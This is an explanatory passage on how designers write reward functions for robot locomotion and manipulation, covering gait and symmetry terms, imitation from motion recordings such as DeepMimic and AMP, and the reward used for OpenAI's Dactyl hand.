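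In *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots*, Singh, Benallegue and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in simulation for two human-sized robots, with fixed timing. The larger robot, HRP-5P, was meant to stand on one foot for 0.75 seconds and then on both for 0.35 seconds. For JVRC-1, the times were 0.80 and 0.20 seconds. A designer who wanted a brisker walk would have chosen shorter times. The team also rewarded keeping the head above the hips, to stop the robot from leaning back and swaying, but wrote no term for the direction of the feet.

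### Symmetry inside and outside the reward

The penalty for feet that are far apart during a hop puts symmetry into the reward. More often, designers put it into the training procedure. Siekmann and colleagues added a mirror loss, which in its usual form is

$$L_{\text{mirror}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(s)-M_a\,\pi(M_s\,s)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$, $M_s$ swaps left and right in the state and $M_a$ swaps them in the action. If the robot stumbles to the left, it should respond with the mirror image of its response to a stumble to the right. Training minimizes this loss while maximizing the return. The SayTap team's averaging of the network's output with its mirror image serves the same purpose.

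Feng and colleagues think the lack of such a device may explain why the G1's legs move unevenly. Training can settle on any stable rhythm that satisfies the reward, and many such rhythms are slightly lopsided. This is a guess, because the researchers do not know in detail how the manufacturer trained its controller.

Symmetry can also help a robot learn. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) describes a method meant for training humanoids directly on the real machine, where every fall is expensive. The method adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to its training data and makes the joint controllers stiffer. Together, these changes cut falls during training by 81 percent. It is unclear how much of the reduction is due to symmetry, but even a designer with no opinion about lopsided walking would have a reason to use symmetry.

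### The humanoid that hopped

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why a team chose its gait terms. The team wanted a reward that would constrain the movement of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, as little as possible. They listed the terms used in earlier studies, started their own reward with very few, and added others after watching what the robot did.

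The team first trained the simulated robot using only terms for following commands, which compare the robot's velocity and orientation with what the user asked for. The robot jumped along with both feet. This met the commands, but the team judged it "not desirable walking behavior".

They found five changes that each produced walking when added to the command terms:

- a reward for keeping the body at a set height
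- a clock, both in the reward and as an input to the policy
- a different amount of random exploration during training
- a reward for changes in which feet touch the ground
- a reward for having a single foot on the ground

The change in exploration leaves the reward the same. So if more or less randomness can turn a hop into a walk, the command terms did not clearly favor hopping, and the hop was partly due to chance in the search. A team that dislikes hopping can add a reward term that penalizes it or adjust the training until the robot happens to walk.

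The team chose the single-foot reward as the most reliable and least constraining option, and it needed no tuning. A strict version would penalize ordinary walking whenever both feet are down, so they added a grace period. The robot gets the reward if exactly one foot was on the ground at any time in the last 0.2 seconds. Hopping on two feet never earns the reward, because both feet are either down or in the air. Running earns it as long as the robot is never airborne for more than 0.2 seconds, and so does hopping on one leg.

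When the command was to stand, the team gave the contact reward in full wherever the robot's feet were. They rejected a reward for having both feet on the ground because it would penalize the steps a robot may need to take when someone pushes it. It would also lead a robot coming to a halt to plant its feet in the nearest position instead of the most stable one. Digit learned to stand still without that reward, since most of the other terms are higher when it does.

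The table lists the terms that concern gait and posture. A hat marks the value that the designers chose.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-foot contact | 1 if exactly one foot touched the ground at some time in the last 0.2 s, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | Walking instead of hopping |
| Air time | $t_{\text{air}}-0.4$ for each foot, when it lands | 1 | Slower steps |
| Body height | $e^{-20\lvert h-\hat h\rvert}$ | 0.05 | A constant height |
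| Foot direction | $e^{-\sum\lvert\psi-\hat\psi\rvert}$ | 0.05 | Feet straight ahead, except in turns |
| Foot position, when standing | $e^{-3\lvert p-\hat p\rvert}$ | 0.05 | No odd stances |
| Arm position | $e^{-3\lvert\theta-\hat\theta\rvert}$ | 0.03 | No unwanted arm movements or self-collisions |

The robot loses 0.1 when a foot lands after 0.3 seconds in the air and gains 0.2 when a foot lands after 0.6 seconds. The weight on air time is large because this term applies only when a foot lands. The height term is much stricter than the one Singh, Benallegue and colleagues wrote for their humanoids. A five-centimeter error cuts Digit's height reward to 37 percent of its maximum, but would cut theirs only to 90 percent.

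Van Marum and colleagues apply the label "stylistic" to three smoothness and effort terms and to every term in the table except single-foot contact. Excluding air time, the stylistic terms hold a little under a third of the total weight. The team says that a policy trained without them walks reliably in simulation but may look wrong and, more importantly, may transfer badly to the real robot. They say they do not know why the terms are necessary. The basic reward may be inadequate, or training may fail to find its best policy.

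The label doesn't apply to single-foot contact because the team defined walking as movement in which the feet alternate, so hopping fails the task.

### Digit against a clock and its manufacturer

The team then compared three controllers on the real robot: their own, one trained with Siekmann and colleagues' clock, and the one Agility supplies.

To push Digit the same way each time, the researchers tied a rope to it at a height of 122 centimeters and let a hanging weight pull on the rope for a set time before magnets released the weight. The pulls lasted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and ranged from 79 to 214 newtons, or up to about half the robot's weight. When Digit was standing, the single-foot policy withstood forward and backward pulls better than the clock policy. This fits the team's argument that a clock rewards still feet when the robot is standing, just when it may need to move them quickly.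 But the single-foot policy failed the hardest backward pull, and in the sideways tests it sometimes survived a strong pull and fell at a weaker one.

The team fixed the problem by retraining the policy with the same reward and longer simulated pushes. The original pushes had lasted only 0.02 seconds at up to 800 newtons, or at most 16 newton-seconds. Even the weakest, shortest pull in the tests delivers about as much. The retrained policy passed every test, including pulls of 258 newtons for half a second in all directions. The team doesn't report retraining the clock policy this way, so the evidence about the clock comes mainly from the earlier comparison.

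Different controllers did best in other tests. When commanded to walk at 1 meter per second for ten seconds, the clock policy averaged 1.04 meters per second, the single-foot policy 1.13 and Agility's controller 0.74. The single-foot policy had walked slightly too slowly in simulation, and its speed increased three times as much as the clock policy's when moved to the real robot. Van Marum and colleagues suggest that the clock may have helped the policy transfer from simulation to the robot.

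When the robot Digit turned on the spot for 30 seconds, Agility's controller drifted by up to two meters, far more than the trained policies. But in a one-second turn, the clock policy drifted most, because its clock started abruptly when the robot went from standing to stepping. Agility's controller used the least energy, at least 33 joules per meter less than the trained policies, which stomped audibly. The team guesses that these policies had learned to be ready for a push at any moment.

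### Human biomechanics as a reward

Some recent rewards for humanoids draw on studies of how people walk, without using motion recordings. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) trained the Unitree G1 to stand, walk and run. They rewarded a straight knee while the foot is on the ground, a strong push-off when running, and arms that swing opposite to the legs. They argue that such traits "are not merely stylistic", because in people a straight knee saves muscular effort and arm swing steadies the trunk.

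Each step of a leg tends to twist the body about its vertical axis, and the arms can cancel the twist. The reward for arm swing is

$$r_{\text{arms}}=-L_{\text{total}}^2-0.4\,(L_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{right}})^2$$

where each $L$ is an angular momentum about the vertical axis, for the whole body, the left arm and the right arm. When one arm swings forward and the other back, both turn the body the same way, so the two arm values match and the second part is close to zero. If both arms swing forward together, their values have opposite signs and the penalty is large. The whole-body part concerns balance and could be satisfied in several ways, whereas the other part asks for alternating arms in particular.

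In simulation, the arms and legs largely cancelled each other. The real robot walked with extended knees and coordinated arms, but the team has not yet transferred running to it. They do not compare the policy with one trained without the arm term. Some of the arm swing might have appeared anyway, since they mention that it has emerged in a humanoid trained to save energy.

Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did make that comparison. Their 25-kilogram humanoid has one policy for its legs and another for its arms. The main reward for the arms is

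$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\hat k-k}{1+\lvert\hat k\rvert}\right)^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, $\hat k$ is the value that the commanded movement calls for and $\sigma$ sets how strict the term is. For walking straight ahead, $\hat k$ is zero. A further term rewards the arms for damping any tendency to tip over. Neither formula mentions swinging, yet the arms swung in opposition to the legs.

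The team measured the twisting moment between foot and ground over ten steps. It was smallest and steadiest with the full reward. With free arms and no momentum terms, the peaks were higher and the spread wider, so arms that move without guidance can make walking less steady. The reward controls a closely related quantity, so this result is less surprising than it might seem. The robot also recovered better from pushes when it could use its arms in the way the full reward encourages, which is more independent support.

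Designers evidently disagree about how a robot's arms should move. Van Marum and colleagues reward Digit for keeping its arms near a set pose, Panchal and colleagues limit how fast a humanoid's arms can accelerate, and Lee and colleagues reward arm movement whenever it steadies the body. Each team can give an engineering reason for its choice.

Measurements of human walking could also become reward terms. Feng and colleagues combine several measurements into a single score, half for symmetry and half for resemblance to people, and suggest using such measures in training. In the part of the score that compares the shapes of movements, joint angles count for 50 percent, joint torques for 30 and power for 20. Although the measurements are facts about people, the designer chooses these weights, and one who cared most about power would choose different ones and might get a different walk.

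### Are gait terms only aids to transfer?

One could argue that gait terms don't reflect human taste but exist to make a policy work on a real machine, and that a pleasant walk is a by-product. Several results support this. Digit's arm term reduces the risk that the robot hits itself, and the clock policy's speed changed less between simulator and reality. Mirrored experience is part of a method that prevents most falls in training, and rewards on angular momentum help a humanoid keep its balance.

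But the claim does not cover the most important choice in the Digit study. Van Marum and colleagues describe the hop as undesirable walking, and they don't report that it failed on the real robot or that they tried it there. They also call the rapid stepping that the air-time term corrects "stylistically" too fast. Heess and colleagues had no real robot to protect and still sorted their gaits into pleasing and unsatisfactory ones. A gait term can also make a real robot less capable. For example, a reward for keeping both feet down would make it less able to handle a push.

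Van Marum and colleagues report no hardware tests in which they removed their stylistic terms, and they say a more exhaustive analysis might shorten the list. Without such tests, it is unclear which terms help with transfer and which only reflect the designers' taste.

Ratings by onlookers can at least show that people care about gait even when no robot is at risk. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) reports a study in which 46 people compared pairs of movements by a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. One agent had learned only from rewards, mostly for moving forward, while the other had first learned to follow recordings of people. The two earned similar returns, but the raters broadly preferred the agent trained on recordings, so they were responding to something the reward did not measure.

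## Style learned from motion recordings

In the study of 46 viewers, raters preferred a humanoid that had learned from recordings of people. Instead of writing more gait terms, a designer can reward a robot for how closely its movement resembles a recording. Computer animators developed the main methods for this, and engineers later used them on real robots.

### Following a single clip

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) wanted to avoid the flailing arms and peculiar gaits of agents like those Heess and colleagues trained. They thought writing extra penalties on effort or impacts took a lot of human insight and often helped only a little. In *DeepMimic*, they instead rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching one clip of motion capture, a recording of how a person's body moves.

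The policy receives a phase variable, which runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and indicates which pose the character should be in. The imitation reward is

$$r^I=0.65\,r^p+0.1\,r^v+0.15\,r^e+0.1\,r^c$$

The four terms compare the character's joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions, and center of mass with those in the clip. Each is an exponential of the squared error. The term for hands and feet, for instance, is

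$$r^e=\exp\Big(-40\sum_{e}\lVert\hat p_e-p_e\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $p_e$ is the position of a hand or foot in meters and $\hat p_e$ is its position in the clip. If both hands and both feet are 10 centimeters out of place, the term falls from 1 to 0.20. The clip supplies the movement, but people decided that joint angles should count 6.5 times as much as the center of mass.

The clip is also used outside the reward, to start each episode at a random moment in the motion. An agent learning a backflip therefore begins some episodes in midair and can practice the landing before it knows how to jump. The humanoid learned to walk, cartwheel and backflip this way. The team also trained a tyrannosaur, using hand-made animation instead of recordings.

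Following a clip fixes the timing of a movement as well as its style. A robot that has to turn more sharply than the recorded person loses some imitation reward. A designer with a large collection of clips also needs a way to select the right one at each moment, which according to *AMP* (2021) takes significant extra machinery.

### Adversarial motion priors

*AMP* (adversarial motion priors) removes the need to follow any particular clip. A motion prior is a learned reward for moving like the examples in a set of recordings. The agent may combine the recorded movements in any order, as long as each short piece of its movement looks as if it came from the recordings.

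A second neural network, the discriminator, measures this. Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy controls the simulated body for a while. This produces many state transitions, which are pairs $(s,s')$ of a state and the one that follows it.
2. The training program draws a similar number of transitions from the recordings.
3. The discriminator $D$ assigns a number to every transition. Training adjusts it toward 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for those from the agent.
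4. A formula turns the discriminator's output for each of the agent's transitions into a style reward, and the program adds the task reward.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total.

As the agent's movement improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences. Its loss, the quantity that its own training minimizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]+\frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

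The first two parts are squared errors, which is why researchers call this a least-squares loss. The third is a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing steeply around the recorded movements. Without it, a policy that had nearly matched them could overshoot and move away again.

The style reward is

$$r^s=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

| Discriminator output | Meaning | Style reward |
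|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks like the recordings | 1 |
| 0 | Could be either | 0.75 |
| −1 | Looks like the agent | 0 |

A perfect imitator would earn 0.75, not 1. To see why, let $p_{\text{rec}}$ and $p_{\text{agent}}$ be how often a transition occurs in the recordings and in the agent's movement. Leaving aside the gradient penalty, the output that minimizes the loss is

$$D=\frac{p_{\text{rec}}-p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{rec}}+p_{\text{agent}}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r^s=1-\left(\frac{p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{rec}}+p_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2$$

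If the two frequencies are equal, the discriminator's output is 0. If a movement is nine times as common in the agent as in the recordings, the reward drops to 0.19. The reward for a movement therefore depends on how often it appears in the recordings, so a designer who adds more clips of trotting raises the reward for trotting. In practice, the policy may learn only a few of the recorded movements, a failure known as mode collapse.

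The total reward is a weighted sum, $r=w^g r^g+w^s r^s$, where $r^g$ is the task reward. *AMP* used 0.5 for both weights.

### 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether such a prior could replace the long list of hand-written style terms for a real robot, the Unitree A1. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place.

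A dog's body differs from the A1's, so the team first retargeted the recordings, converting them into movements of the robot's body. They calculated the joint angles that would reproduce the positions of tracked points on the dog and derived the speeds from the changes between frames. The task reward covered only the commanded speed and turning rate. It had a weight of 0.35, and the style reward had a weight of 0.65. Training ran 5,280 simulated robots for 16 hours on one graphics card, which amounted to about 4.2 years of robot time. As in DeepMimic, episodes began from recorded poses.

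The team compared this policy with one trained on the standard hand-written reward, which includes 13 style terms, and with one trained on the task reward alone. The table shows the simulation results.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Dog recordings | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
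| No style terms | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Dog recordings | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| No style terms | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

Without style terms, the robot moved by vibrating its legs at high speed and hammering the ground. It followed the commands with an error of at most 0.02 meters per second. But at the lowest speed, its cost of transport implies that the 12-kilogram robot used roughly 700 watts of mechanical power, compared with about 45 watts for the policy trained on the dog's motion. The vibration exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and the team considered it too violent to try on the real robot.

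The recordings and the hand-written terms both prevented the vibration. The policy trained on recordings used 21 to 32 percent less energy per meter than the one trained with hand-written terms, but it did not follow commands better overall. It followed them more closely at 0.8 meters per second and less closely at 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6, although the difference at the two highest speeds was only 0.01, within the variation the team reports.

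The energy result needs careful interpretation because the hand-written reward penalized torque but not energy. Kordos and colleagues did penalize energy and reported a cost of transport of 0.28 for the Unitree Go2. The robots, simulators and possibly the measure of power differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that copying a dog is not the most effective way to save energy.

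The policy trained on the dog recordings also worked on the real A1. The robot followed a route with sharp turns and moved at speeds that did not appear in the recordings. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 meters per second, the robot changed from a pace to a canter.

Escontrela and colleagues' robot paced, swinging its two left legs together and then its two right legs. The simplest explanation is that it learned the pace from the dog's recorded motion. None of the energy-trained robots described earlier paced, and Fu and colleagues' A1, which was trained to save energy, trotted at 0.9 meters per second. Escontrela and colleagues call pacing the best gait at low speeds, but they didn't compare its energy use with that of a trot at the same speed.

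### What people still choose

A motion prior replaces formulas for style with examples chosen by people, who must first decide whose movement to record. One dataset in *AMP* is a single clip of an actor walking like a zombie, and the method learns that walk as readily as any other. For *EMoG* (2026), a team instructed eight professional performers to portray six emotional styles of walking, recorded them, and transferred the motions to a humanoid. The robot's sad walk comes from what these performers thought sadness looks like and from how they happen to walk.

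*MotionPersona* (2025), a computer animation study, separates the performer's influence from that of the requested style in recordings of people walking and running in nine styles. Speed, jerk and sway differed about ten times as much between performers as between styles. Measurements of body shape explained at most 7.5 percent of the differences between performers, so adjusting a recording for the performer's height and build would leave most of their personal manner in place.

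The choice of clips limits what a robot can do. In *AMP*, a character trained only on recordings of walking learned only to walk. Designers may also decide not to use recordings for some movements. For highly dynamic movements, *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends weakening or removing the prior learned from recordings, though it reports that the prior helped with steady gaits such as walking and goose-stepping. Goose-stepping is a military convention that a robot would be unlikely to discover by saving energy.

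The designer also decides which features of movement the discriminator receives. When the *AMP* researchers left out velocities, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground held a fixed pose instead. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual pose and speed features with ones for the center of mass, momentum and contact forces. At the same success rate, its simulated humanoid withstood pushes 16.7 percent stronger than one trained with an ordinary adversarial prior could, and it recovered in about half the time. The reference movements came from an optimization program, so the experiment changed the data as well as the features. A later method, *FMP* (2026), lets the designer apply the prior to only some parts of the body, for instance to imitate a person's arms but not their legs.

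Matching two different bodies requires judgment too, and some familiar reward terms turn up again at this stage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, retarget human recordings by minimizing

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{vec}}+\beta L_{\text{foot}}+\gamma L_{\text{smo}}$$

The objective for adapting a person's recorded motion to a robot has three parts. The first keeps the robot's limbs pointing in the same directions as the person's, the second keeps its feet still on the ground when the person's are, and the third penalizes joint acceleration. People set the weight of each part, so a preference for smooth movement can enter through the data before anyone writes the reward.

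Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, also adjust the timing. If the robot is $k$ times as tall as the performer, they multiply the duration of the clip by $\sqrt{k}$, so a robot half as tall performs the movement in about 71 percent of the time. This scaling has a basis in physics because it keeps the Froude number the same. They also add a mirror image of every recording, which removes any difference between the performer's left and right sides. That choice has no such basis, and someone who wanted the robot to keep a performer's slight limp would not have made it.

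Designers must also decide how much weight to give style relative to the task. Escontrela and colleagues gave style nearly twice the weight of the task, while *AMP* weighted them equally. *DAMP*, a method for humanoids, changes the balance during training. When *RuN* (2025) removed the task reward, its humanoid imitated the reference movements better but failed at the task.

### Evolution and human preference

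Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use to evolution, which has given dogs efficient ways of moving over millions of years. One could go further and argue that a reward learned from a dog contains no human preference, because nobody decided how the dog should bend its legs and the designers only copied what had evolved.

The usual reply is that the learned reward encodes a human judgment because a person chose the dog. A designer who preferred the way cats move could have used a cat, and the discriminator would have learned a different reward. Designers also chose the 4.5 seconds of clips, the weight of 0.65, and whether to copy an animal at all. People also bred the German Shepherd, so natural selection wasn't the only influence on its gait.

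But this reply is weaker than it seems. The team used a dog dataset that other researchers had already made, so the choice may reflect what was available more than a preference for German Shepherds. Choosing a recording also doesn't mean judging everything in it, because a recording, unlike a hand-written reward term, includes many details that nobody considered. The designers wanted natural movement that would work on a real robot. They may have had no opinion about whether the robot should pace or trot at 1 meter per second, yet the recordings influenced that too.

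Evolution also shaped the dog's body for demands the robot doesn't face, such as hunting, scratching and reproducing. The dog's gait may happen to save energy on the robot too, but engineers have to measure this each time.

The objection is therefore right about many details of the gait, which the robot learns whether or not anyone judged them good, but the decision to imitate that gait still reflects a human judgment.

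### The same preference as a formula and as data

Recordings can come from the robot itself rather than an animal. Li and colleagues wanted their six-legged robot to walk in a tripod gait, so they first trained it on flat ground with the hand-written gait terms described earlier. They then recorded 9.6 seconds of its walking and used this as the dataset for an adversarial prior while the robot learned to cross slopes and stairs.

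The designers' formulas produced the recordings, so the recordings reflect the designers' preference about gait. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing two forms of the same preference. The team tested the method in five sets of trials on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, using a diagonal gait instead of the tripod gait.

| Height of steps | Basic reward | With gait terms | With the recorded gait |
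|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |

The robot climbed better with the prior based on the recorded gait, but worse with the gait terms. Li and colleagues think the gait terms constrained the robot too tightly for it to explore. Those terms fix the timing and foot heights at values that suit flat ground, whereas the prior let the robot change how quickly it stepped as long as its movement still resembled the recordings.

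Part of the difference may come from the weights. Two of the gait terms had a weight of 4 and one had a weight of 10, compared with 1 for the prior. In simulation, a very high weight on the prior also slowed learning. Lower weights on the gait terms might have done less harm, but the team doesn't report testing them.

### Humanoids and recorded people

Most recent work of this kind uses recordings of people to train humanoids. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made one of the more direct comparisons with hand-written rewards. They trained policies with the kind of reward van Marum and colleagues wrote for Digit and with Jeon and colleagues' potential-based shaping, then added an adversarial prior learned from recordings to the same rewards. The policies trained without recordings followed commanded speeds more closely but moved the least naturally.

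Their own method replaces the discriminator with a network that they train on the recordings in advance and then freeze. Given the robot's current pose and the commanded speed, the network generates the next poses a person might take, and the policy earns reward for matching them. The team argues that a discriminator's single score is too vague because it can't indicate which joint is wrong. *FMP* adds the practical reason that an adversarial prior needs new training for every policy.

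Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran a comparison on Atlas R1, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. They recorded about three hours of human walking, sprinting, sidestepping and turning. One policy learned to imitate these recordings, given the full reference pose as input. A second policy learned to reproduce the first one's behavior using only the robot's own sensors and a commanded velocity. In the last stage, half of the simulated robots continued to imitate recordings while the other half practiced arbitrary commands.

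The team compared this policy with one trained without human data, which was rewarded for following commands and staying upright. Both received the same observations and trained with the same variation in the simulated world. They followed commands about equally well and withstood similar pushes. The policy trained without recordings usually reached high speeds sooner, but the one trained on human recordings straightened its knees, coordinated its arms and legs better, and rolled from heel to toe, with smoother and quieter steps.

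Several of these traits look like habits of the recorded people. The robot shuffled at low speeds because the data included slow shuffling, and the team thinks its gradual acceleration comes from the way people speed up. Another robot, Atlas D1, also rolled from heel to toe, although its feet are not shaped like human feet. The energy-limited humanoid BRUCE did not learn this movement. Nobody has shown that heel-to-toe rolling helps Atlas D1, so the robot may do it only because people do.

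The team also varied the share of simulated robots that imitated recordings. When none did, the robot lost much of its human style during the last stage, and its torso wiggled as it walked. When all did, the robot failed to follow a command to step sideways and fell, because sideways steps were rare in the data. The team chose an even split as a practical compromise. This share serves much the same purpose as the 0.65 in the dog experiment, but is easier to interpret.

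Imitating human recordings doesn't reliably reduce a robot's energy use. *PRIOR* (2026) reports that a humanoid walked more smoothly and efficiently with a human-like reference gait than without one, but it infers this from higher rewards, which are weaker evidence than measured energy use. By contrast, *GaitSpan* (2026) finds that on the Unitree G1, a policy trained on human demonstrations used more energy over most of the range of speeds than one that developed its running from the robot's own walk. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the G1's knees do work that people do with their ankles.

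Some teams now use too much data for anyone to judge each clip. *SONIC* (2025) describes a humanoid controller that learned to follow 700 hours of motion capture "without manual reward engineering". *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) adds movements reconstructed from video. At this scale, teams choose archives rather than individual performers, and the robot's manner depends on who appears in those archives and how often. The claim about reward engineering is slightly overstated, because training a policy to follow recordings still requires a measure of how closely it follows them, and somebody has to decide whether a misplaced hand matters more than a wrong joint angle.

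Designers still use hand-written penalties alongside learned style. *T-GMP* (2026) combines a discriminator with terms for following commands, placing the feet, moving smoothly and saving energy. It reports that the learned style makes training much less sensitive to the other weights, so the team can reuse one set with little adjustment. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid whose designers put its appearance first, and found that rewards alone could not produce proper foot movements. When the team removed one of its reference motions, which came from a model-based controller rather than a person, the robot took rapid little steps without lifting its feet properly.

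## Rewards for handling objects

Most of the reward terms described so far concern how a robot moves. When a robot hand turns a block, people care more about whether the block ends up facing the right way, and few people have an opinion about which finger should push it. A reward for handling objects might therefore contain no preference about style. In 2018, a team at the AI company OpenAI described its own reward in similar terms.

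### The reward for Dactyl

OpenAI's system, called Dactyl, controls the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained its policy entirely in simulation, without human demonstrations. A block rests on the palm, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation without dropping it. As soon as the hand succeeds, a new target appears. The reward at each time step is

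$$r_t=(d_t-d_{t+1})+5\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{goal reached}\}-20\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{block dropped}\}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target. A goal counts as reached when this angle falls below 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. An episode ends when the hand drops the block, reaches 50 goals in a row or spends 8 seconds on one goal without reaching it.

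The formula has no terms for energy, smoothness or finger position. The team wanted smooth commands to protect the real hand, but averaged each command with earlier ones instead of adding a smoothness term to the reward.

### Progress toward the target

The first part of the reward rises with every radian that the block turns toward the target and falls by the same amount for every radian it turns away. A hand that rocks the block back and forth therefore gains almost nothing, unlike the simulated cyclist that collected reward by riding in circles.

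How close this comes to potential-based shaping depends on the discount factor. If the potential is minus the remaining angle, the theorem on shaping calls for a reward of $d_t-\gamma d_{t+1}$. Dactyl's discount factor was 0.998 for time steps of 0.08 seconds, so

$$d_t-d_{t+1}=\underbrace{(d_t-0.998\,d_{t+1})}_{\text{potential-based shaping}}-\;0.002\,d_{t+1}$$

The remaining term is a small penalty at every step for the angle the block still has to turn. If the block stays half a turn from its target for the full 8 seconds, the penalty adds up to about 0.6, compared with 5 for reaching the goal. A hand that turns the block faster therefore scores slightly higher.

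The change of targets matters more, because each new target puts the block far from its goal again, and strict potential-based shaping would subtract points for that jump. Dactyl's formula measures both angles from the same target, so no points are lost in the jump and the hand keeps those it gained by turning the block. Reaching a target half a turn away is then worth up to 8.14 points, and reaching one a quarter-turn away is worth up to 6.57. Under the strict form, only the 5 points for reaching the target would count.

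### The price of a drop

One drop cancels four goal bonuses. To see how cautious this should make the hand, suppose that it faces a half-turn, succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise drops the block. If it ignores later goals, trying is worthwhile when

$$8.14\,p>20\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{20}{28.14}\approx 0.71$$

If a half-turn has less than a 71 percent chance of success, the hand would do better to hold still until time runs out. But later goals matter a lot in practice, because with a discount factor of 0.998, a reward one minute away is still worth 22 percent of an immediate one. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which a half-turn is worth trying, under Dactyl's penalty and two others.

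| Penalty for a drop | Ignoring later goals | If success brings another 20 points from later goals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 15% |
| 20 (Dactyl) | 71% | 42% |
| 100 | 92% | 78% |

The penalty of 20 for dropping the block reflects a judgment about how bad a drop is. A designer who imagined the hand holding a wine glass instead would have chosen a larger penalty.

It is less clear how much that judgment affects the hand's behavior. A drop ends the episode and with it the chance to reach further goals, so training would discourage drops even without a penalty. Andrychowicz and colleagues retrained the policy without its memory and without various random changes to the simulated world, but they report no test with a different penalty.

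### "Do not encode any prior"

In describing how the trained hand held its objects, Andrychowicz and colleagues write that they "do not encode any prior into the reward function". The hand used several grips that people use, including a pinch between two fingertips, a three-fingered grip and a power grasp with the whole hand. It also moved its fingers in turn to keep hold of the block and used gravity to help turn it, though the reward has no terms for any of these techniques.

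The hand's use of its little finger is stronger evidence that the designers did not write a preference for human grips into the reward. People mostly use the index and middle fingers for precise grips, but the policy tended to use the little finger. On the Shadow hand, this finger has one more joint than the index, middle and ring fingers, which probably makes it the most agile of the four. A reward that favored human grips would more likely have led the hand to use its index finger.

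But the designers made several other choices that affected the result. They decided that the hand should turn a block, that an error of 23 degrees was acceptable and that the penalty for a drop should equal the reward for reaching four goals. A tolerance of 23 degrees is tight enough to show a particular face of the block, but far too loose for fitting a peg into a hole. The progress term also reflects a belief about learning, that a block is closer to success when the remaining angle is smaller.

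The researchers also chose a human-shaped hand. In *Learning Dexterity*, a set of slides about the project, Paino, Petron and colleagues (2019) call the human hand "a universal end-effector", meaning a robot-arm attachment that suits any job. They add that controlling such a hand was a long-standing goal that classical robotics had not achieved. These are reasonable grounds, but the choice also helps explain the human grips, since a gripper with two fingers cannot form a three-fingered grip.

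Locking one of the wrist joints also seems to have changed how the hand held the block. The team locked it because the hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and because that joint broke more often than any other. The policy trained with the joint locked handled the block "much more deliberately" and often used the human-like grips. On the real hand, the median number of goals reached in a row rose from 13 to 28.5, although the team ran only ten trials of each version and ran them at different times.

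The claim is right if "prior" means an opinion about how to hold the block, because a designer with strong views about grips would have had to add a term to the reward. But people chose the 0.4, the 5 and the 20 to suit what they wanted from the hand, so the claim is wrong if "prior" means any human judgment.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, kept all three parts of the reward, with the same bonus and penalty. They made their new judgments in choosing the goals. An existing program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the hand received the steps one at a time. Because the top face proved far easier to turn than the others, the team limited the goals to turning that face and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top, although people often turn side faces without flipping the cube. The best policy averaged 26.8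 completed steps per trial over ten trials, and in two of them it completed all 43 steps of a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube.

### Rewards for using the fingertips

Other designers reward a particular way of holding an object. Yin and colleagues, whose robot hand turns objects by touch alone, used more reward terms than OpenAI.

| What the term concerns | Dactyl | The hand that works by touch |
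|---|---|---|
| Turning the object | Angle gained toward a target | Angle turned about a chosen axis |
| Reaching a target | Bonus of 5 | No targets |
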